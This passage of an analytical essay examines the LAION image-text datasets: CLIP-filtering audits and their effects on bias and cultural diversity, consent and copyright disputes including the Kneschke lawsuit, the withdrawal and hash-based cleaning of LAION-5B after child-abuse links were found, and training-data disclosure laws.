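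Hong and her co-authors also found signs of stereotyping. Texts containing "girl" or "queen" passed more often if they also mentioned women, as did texts containing "technology" or "career" if they mentioned men. Some of this may be accurate matching, since a queen is a woman. The team listed only the words with the widest gaps, and in a long list some gaps will be wide by chance.

A low pass rate doesn't prove that CLIP is biased against a group, because the group's captions may be worse. The team acknowledges that some groups' pictures may come from websites with better alt-text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people to rate the captions, then compare the groups' pass rates for equally good captions.

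The filter handled explicit content better than the critics' argument would suggest. The team looked up the websites behind 400,000 pairs. About 4,100 pairs came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classed as unsafe, mostly for pornography, nudity or violence. The filter kept 25 per cent of these, compared with an average of 30 per cent, so such sites' share of the data fell slightly.

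The team then read the texts from those sites and found 211 that were sexually explicit. Only 11 of them, about 5 per cent, passed the CLIP filter, so explicit text became roughly six times rarer as a share of the data. But the same rate would leave around 350,000 explicit texts in the full filtered pool, and DataComp had already run a separate filter for explicit material before CLIP. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 11 texts. The team did not inspect the images or count hateful captions, so the audit doesn't show whether CLIP filtering makes racist text more or less common. The figures from Girrbach and colleagues on crime-related captions don't show this either, because they describe LAION-400M only after filtering.

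### What filtering does to a trained model

An audit of the data can't show whether filtering produces a better model. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the same model on three sets of 5 billion English image-text pairs: a random sample, pairs selected by CLIP, and pairs selected by a classifier that the team had trained to recognise matching captions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after 30 billion training examples.

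| Test | Random sample | CLIP filter | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western-centric tests, average | 76.8 | 77.9 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Correct caption for a COCO image | 63.0 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Cultural diversity tests, average | 50.5 | 45.0 | 38.2 |
| Location of Dollar Street photographs | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |

CLIP filtering helped a little on the Western-centric tests, which resemble those DataComp used to judge filters, but did considerable harm on cultural diversity. All three sets were in English, so CLIP's trouble with other languages can't explain the loss.

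Filtering also compared less well as training went on. After a billion examples, the CLIP-filtered set was 3.4 points ahead on the Western-centric tests and only 0.8 behind on cultural diversity. After 30 billion, the lead had shrunk to 1.1 points and the deficit had grown to 5.5. Filtering therefore looks most useful when computing power is limited. With longer training, a model seems to handle poor captions without filtering, but it can't learn from pictures the filter has removed.

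Two of the results count against blaming CLIP in particular. The team's own classifier reduced cultural diversity even more, so the problem may lie in selecting for a close match, whichever model does it. The CLIP-filtered data also did best on one measure of gender bias. In the "Male" or "Female" test, the model trained on the random sample ended up 31 points away from an even split, while the one trained on CLIP-filtered data ended up only 14 points away and was closer in all five of the team's measurements. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the critics' argument, and Wang and colleagues don't explain it.

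### Choosing by subject

Dataset builders don't have to use a CLIP score. OpenAI had no CLIP to filter with when it built the training dataset for the original model, so it relied on a list of search terms and limited the number of image-text pairs for each term. The open-source project MetaCLIP has since reconstructed this approach, and MetaCLIP 2 (2025) extends it to languages worldwide.

Selecting by subject avoids several of the critics' objections. It isn't circular, it doesn't use CLIP against OpenAI's advice, and it doesn't reject an accurate caption for scoring 0.28. The limit on each subject also keeps common subjects from crowding out rare ones. Wang and colleagues used a related method, rebalancing their data by language. This raised their model's success at finding the right Swahili caption for an image from 20.5 to 34.2 per cent, while its ImageNet score fell only from 71.5 to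 71.2 per cent. They note that MetaCLIP 2 had found a similar overall benefit.

But selecting by a list of terms doesn't check whether a caption fits its image, or whether either is offensive. A pornographic picture with "nun" in its alt-text would count as an example of a nun, and might take the place of a real one under the limit. Limiting the number of plumbers also doesn't change the share of them who are men. Builders who select this way still need a separate check for explicit and hateful material, and someone has to choose the terms.

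## Consent, copyright and duties before release

Even a perfect filter would have left LAION with pictures of people who never agreed to appear in a training dataset. Birhane and colleagues argue that putting a photograph online does not mean consenting to its use in training models. LAION did not notify the people pictured in LAION-400M or ask their permission, and companies may profit from their likenesses without paying them. A person might delete a photograph from a website and assume it is gone while researchers still hold copies. Birhane and colleagues also object that LAION left the removal of such data to the dataset's users.

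### What counts as consent

LAION gave its fullest answer in 2022, in the datasheet for the larger dataset, which accompanies the paper *LAION-5B*. A datasheet is a standard set of questions that dataset builders answer about their data. In it, LAION's team confirms that it notified nobody. On consent, the team argues that it followed robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated programs which pages to avoid, and that "users consent to their sites being crawled". It concedes that the people in a photograph may not have agreed to its upload.

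At most, robots.txt records the wishes of whoever runs the site. If a man posts an intimate picture of a former partner, neither he nor the site's operator can consent for her.

The LAION-5B team told people who wanted their pictures removed that they could look for them on LAION's search page, ask the website hosting them to delete them, or ask LAION to remove the links. This is better than leaving removal to users, but people must first know that the dataset exists. Removing a link also doesn't delete copies that others have already downloaded, and the team estimated that ten machines could download all of LAION-5B in a week.

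The builders' best defence is that nobody could contact everyone pictured in billions of images. The University of Washington's research ethics office told LAION's team that the project needed no review, because the data was public and the team did not intervene in anyone's life. The critics suggest that LAION-400M may violate the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but they don't analyse the law's provisions. The GDPR generally requires organisations to inform people whose data they obtain from other sources, but waives this duty where informing them would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research.

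Publicly available data can include sensitive personal documents. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Rachel Hong and colleagues searched a sample of about 0.1 per cent of CommonPool for personal data. They found credit cards, passports, birth certificates and more than 800 job application documents that they could link to real people. CommonPool's makers had used software to blur faces, but the team estimated that it had missed about 102 million. People who post a CV want employers to read it, and it is hard to see that as consent to any other use.

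### A licence for links

LAION released LAION-400M under CC-BY 4.0, a licence that lets anyone use a work, even commercially, if they credit its maker. On its website, LAION listed this licence but added that the images were "under their copyright". Birhane and colleagues call this "diffusion of responsibility", because it leaves each user to work out which of the 400 million images they may copy.

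LAION's position is legally sound, because it distributes a table of links and can't license photographs that belong to other people. The LAION-5B datasheet states more clearly that LAION owns and licenses the metadata but doesn't own the images or the text. But the table contains the text itself, so the defence that LAION only publishes links doesn't cover captions. Many captions are too short for copyright to protect, but some may be protected.

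The licence also conflicts with LAION's own advice. In the datasheet, the team cites the critics, agrees with them about the risk of reinforcing stereotypes, and warns that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models into production using the dataset as it stands. Yet it released LAION-5B under CC-BY 4.0 too, which permits production use. One of the project's two sponsors was Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. A research-only licence would at least have given LAION grounds to object to commercial use of its table, though not of the images.

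### The wrong article of the directive

The critics write that LAION-400M may violate Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. This article gives press publishers rights over the online use of their publications. According to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), the directive defines a press publication as a collection mainly of journalistic writing. The collection can include other works, so a newspaper's photographs may qualify, but a family snapshot or a shop's product picture does not.

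News pictures matter here because *Who's in and who's out?* found that news and stock-photo sites pass a CLIP filter at high rates. But Article 15 exempts hyperlinks such as LAION's. Szpunar, who advises the EU's highest court, also thinks that training a language model is not an "online use" of press publications, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His opinion concerns Google's Gemini chatbot and doesn't bind the court.

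LAION's real legal risk comes from ordinary copyright. It had to download each image to score it with CLIP, and downloading an image makes a copy. Articles 3 and 4 of the same directive permit some copying for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of digital material to generate information such as patterns or correlations. Article 3 covers research organisations with lawful access to the material, and copyright owners can't opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, unless the owner has reserved the right to make such copies. The critics mention neither article.

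### The photographer's case

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, tested these exceptions by suing LAION. According to the court's summary, reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), LAION downloaded a preview of one of his pictures from a photo agency's website while building LAION-5B in the second half of 2021. The agency's terms banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

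The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024, and the Hamburg Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2025. The appeal judges agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but held that the German versions of both mining exceptions allowed the copying.

Under the general exception, the judges counted comparing an image with its description as data mining, because whether the two match is information. LAION's use of CLIP, which the critics thought ill-advised, therefore helped LAION in court. The agency's ban did not help Kneschke, because a reservation for online works must be machine-readable, and he had not shown that a ban in ordinary prose was machine-readable in 2021.

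When considering the research exception, the judges accepted that LAION is a non-commercial research organisation and that building a dataset is applied research. It did not matter to them that companies could use the dataset, because an open project makes its work available to everyone.

Kneschke then took the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the process a textbook example of data mining.

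The judge said the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the EU's highest court. A few days later, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the German court as about to do so. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. A referral would delay the final judgment.

Even if LAION wins, the reasoning about the agency's ban may not protect a dataset built today. Language models can now read website terms easily, so a court could decide that ordinary prose is now machine-readable. The Hamburg judges also declined to decide whether training a model counts as data mining.

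In a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court held that the general exception covers copies made while compiling training data but not those made during training, according to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025). It also held that a model which has memorised a text contains a copy of it. If higher courts agree, companies that train on a dataset could be liable even if its builder is not. Copyright law would then place responsibility on the dataset's users, roughly as LAION had.

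Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION does not settle the critics' main concern, which is whether the people pictured consented. He sued as the owner of a photograph, and people rarely own the photographs they appear in. A court can find that LAION respected every photographer's copyright without considering whether anyone pictured had agreed.

### What cleaning costs

Birhane and colleagues also argue that collecting data has become far cheaper than repairing it. In an appeal for donations, LAION estimated that every $5,000 would add at least a billion pairs. The critics give no figure for cleaning. As a rough estimate, if people checked a billion pairs at one second each and earned $15 an hour, their wages would come to about $4.2 million, more than 800 times the cost of collection.

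Their main example is the much smaller ImageNet. Its makers released it in 2009 but did not recommend removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories of people until 2019, and they studied blurring faces in 2021. Many users ignored the recommendation. In 2020 the Chinese company Tencent released a larger dataset that kept most of the categories, and Google kept training new models on the unfiltered version.

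The example is weaker evidence of how much work cleaning takes than the authors suggest, because nobody spent those ten years cleaning. Much of the delay came from neglect, which they acknowledge when they complain that the field adopts faster training methods immediately but acts slowly on ethical problems. The example better supports checking a dataset before release, since a later correction doesn't reach the copies and derivatives already in use.

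The authors and the colleagues who helped them suffered nausea, headaches and distress while going through LAION-400M. They worked away from their offices so that co-workers would not see the images.

### What the authors recommend

The paper's recommendations are milder than its criticism. Kahembwe and co-authors recommend a research-only licence for LAION-400M. They also want large institutions to open their private datasets to audits, and they call for trusted independent auditors who would publish their findings.

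Kahembwe and co-authors oppose retracting datasets, although an audit by two of them had led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images. Researchers had found that Tiny Images and two other withdrawn datasets were still circulating on file-sharing sites, and that published papers had used them hundreds of times. Withdrawal also removes access to the official copy for anyone who wants to study what went wrong.

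Kahembwe and co-authors take no position on the hardest question, which is whether an organisation should collect, release or use a dataset that it can't clean. They also ask whether forbidding this would leave large datasets to large companies. I think it would, if organisations had a duty to remove everything harmful. LAION would have had to stop, while companies with more money carried on using datasets that outsiders can't inspect and that the authors suspect have the same problems. A duty to run the checks that already exist would be less of a burden on small groups.

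The authors admit that a research licence restricts what users may do with a picture but does not mean that the person in it has consented.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse. According to *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024), LAION withdrew the dataset at once and spent eight months cleaning it, compared with about five months collecting it.

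The cleaning relied on hashes, which are digital fingerprints computed from files. Child protection organisations keep hashes of known abuse images. LAION had computed hashes for its own images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare the lists without anyone opening an image.

| Source of hashes | Hashes | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
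| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Combined, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to abuse images known to the two organisations, and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands. I don't think it supports the second point. These hashes match only exact copies, so a cropped or resaved image escapes them, as does an image that nobody has reported. The two organisations' lists together matched at most 1,147 links, which means that nearly half of the total came from Thiel's list alone. (Some of those may be false alarms, since he had confirmed only 1,008 working links.)

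The critics had asked how much abuse would be acceptable in a billion images, and pointed out that even 0.1 per cent would mean a million pictures. The rate LAION found was about 2,600 times lower. But such images are illegal in any number, and LAION concluded that current filters can't reliably keep them out. It now advises everyone who collects web data to use hash lists. These lists make one kind of cleaning easy, but none exist for racist captions or for pictures of people who would have refused to be included.

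Human Rights Watch had to report 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm the problem for only some of the links, but it removed all those that were in its dataset.

Re-LAION-5B, released in August 2024, has 5.5 billion pairs and comes in two versions, one of which also excludes most explicit images. LAION partly followed the critics' advice. Researchers must state their affiliation and agree to research use before they can download the dataset. But its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, which again conflicts with the access terms.

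The episode supports the critics' case against relying on retraction, because LAION was still urging laboratories to stop using the old version eight months after withdrawing it. The episode also supports LAION's argument that openness permits scrutiny, since Thiel could examine the dataset only because it was public. But the links had been available for about 21 months before his report.

### Closed datasets and disclosure laws

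Google DeepMind has not released the 100 billion image-text pairs that Wang and colleagues used to study scale. If known abuse images were as common in that dataset as in LAION-5B, it would have contained about 38,000 of them before filtering. Google's filters may have caught them all, but nobody outside the company can check.

Two laws now require some disclosure about training data. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market must publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. These duties began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to describe their training data, including its sources or owners, whether it contains copyrighted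 material or personal information, and whether they cleaned it.

These laws make private training data more transparent, which is part of what the critics wanted. But developers write the summaries themselves, and neither law requires the independent dataset audits the critics called for. The duties apply to those who offer models, so they don't cover a group that only publishes a dataset, as LAION did with LAION-400M, or a company that uses a dataset purely for internal research. Someone reading a summary may learn that a model's training data includes personal information, but not whether their own photograph is in it.
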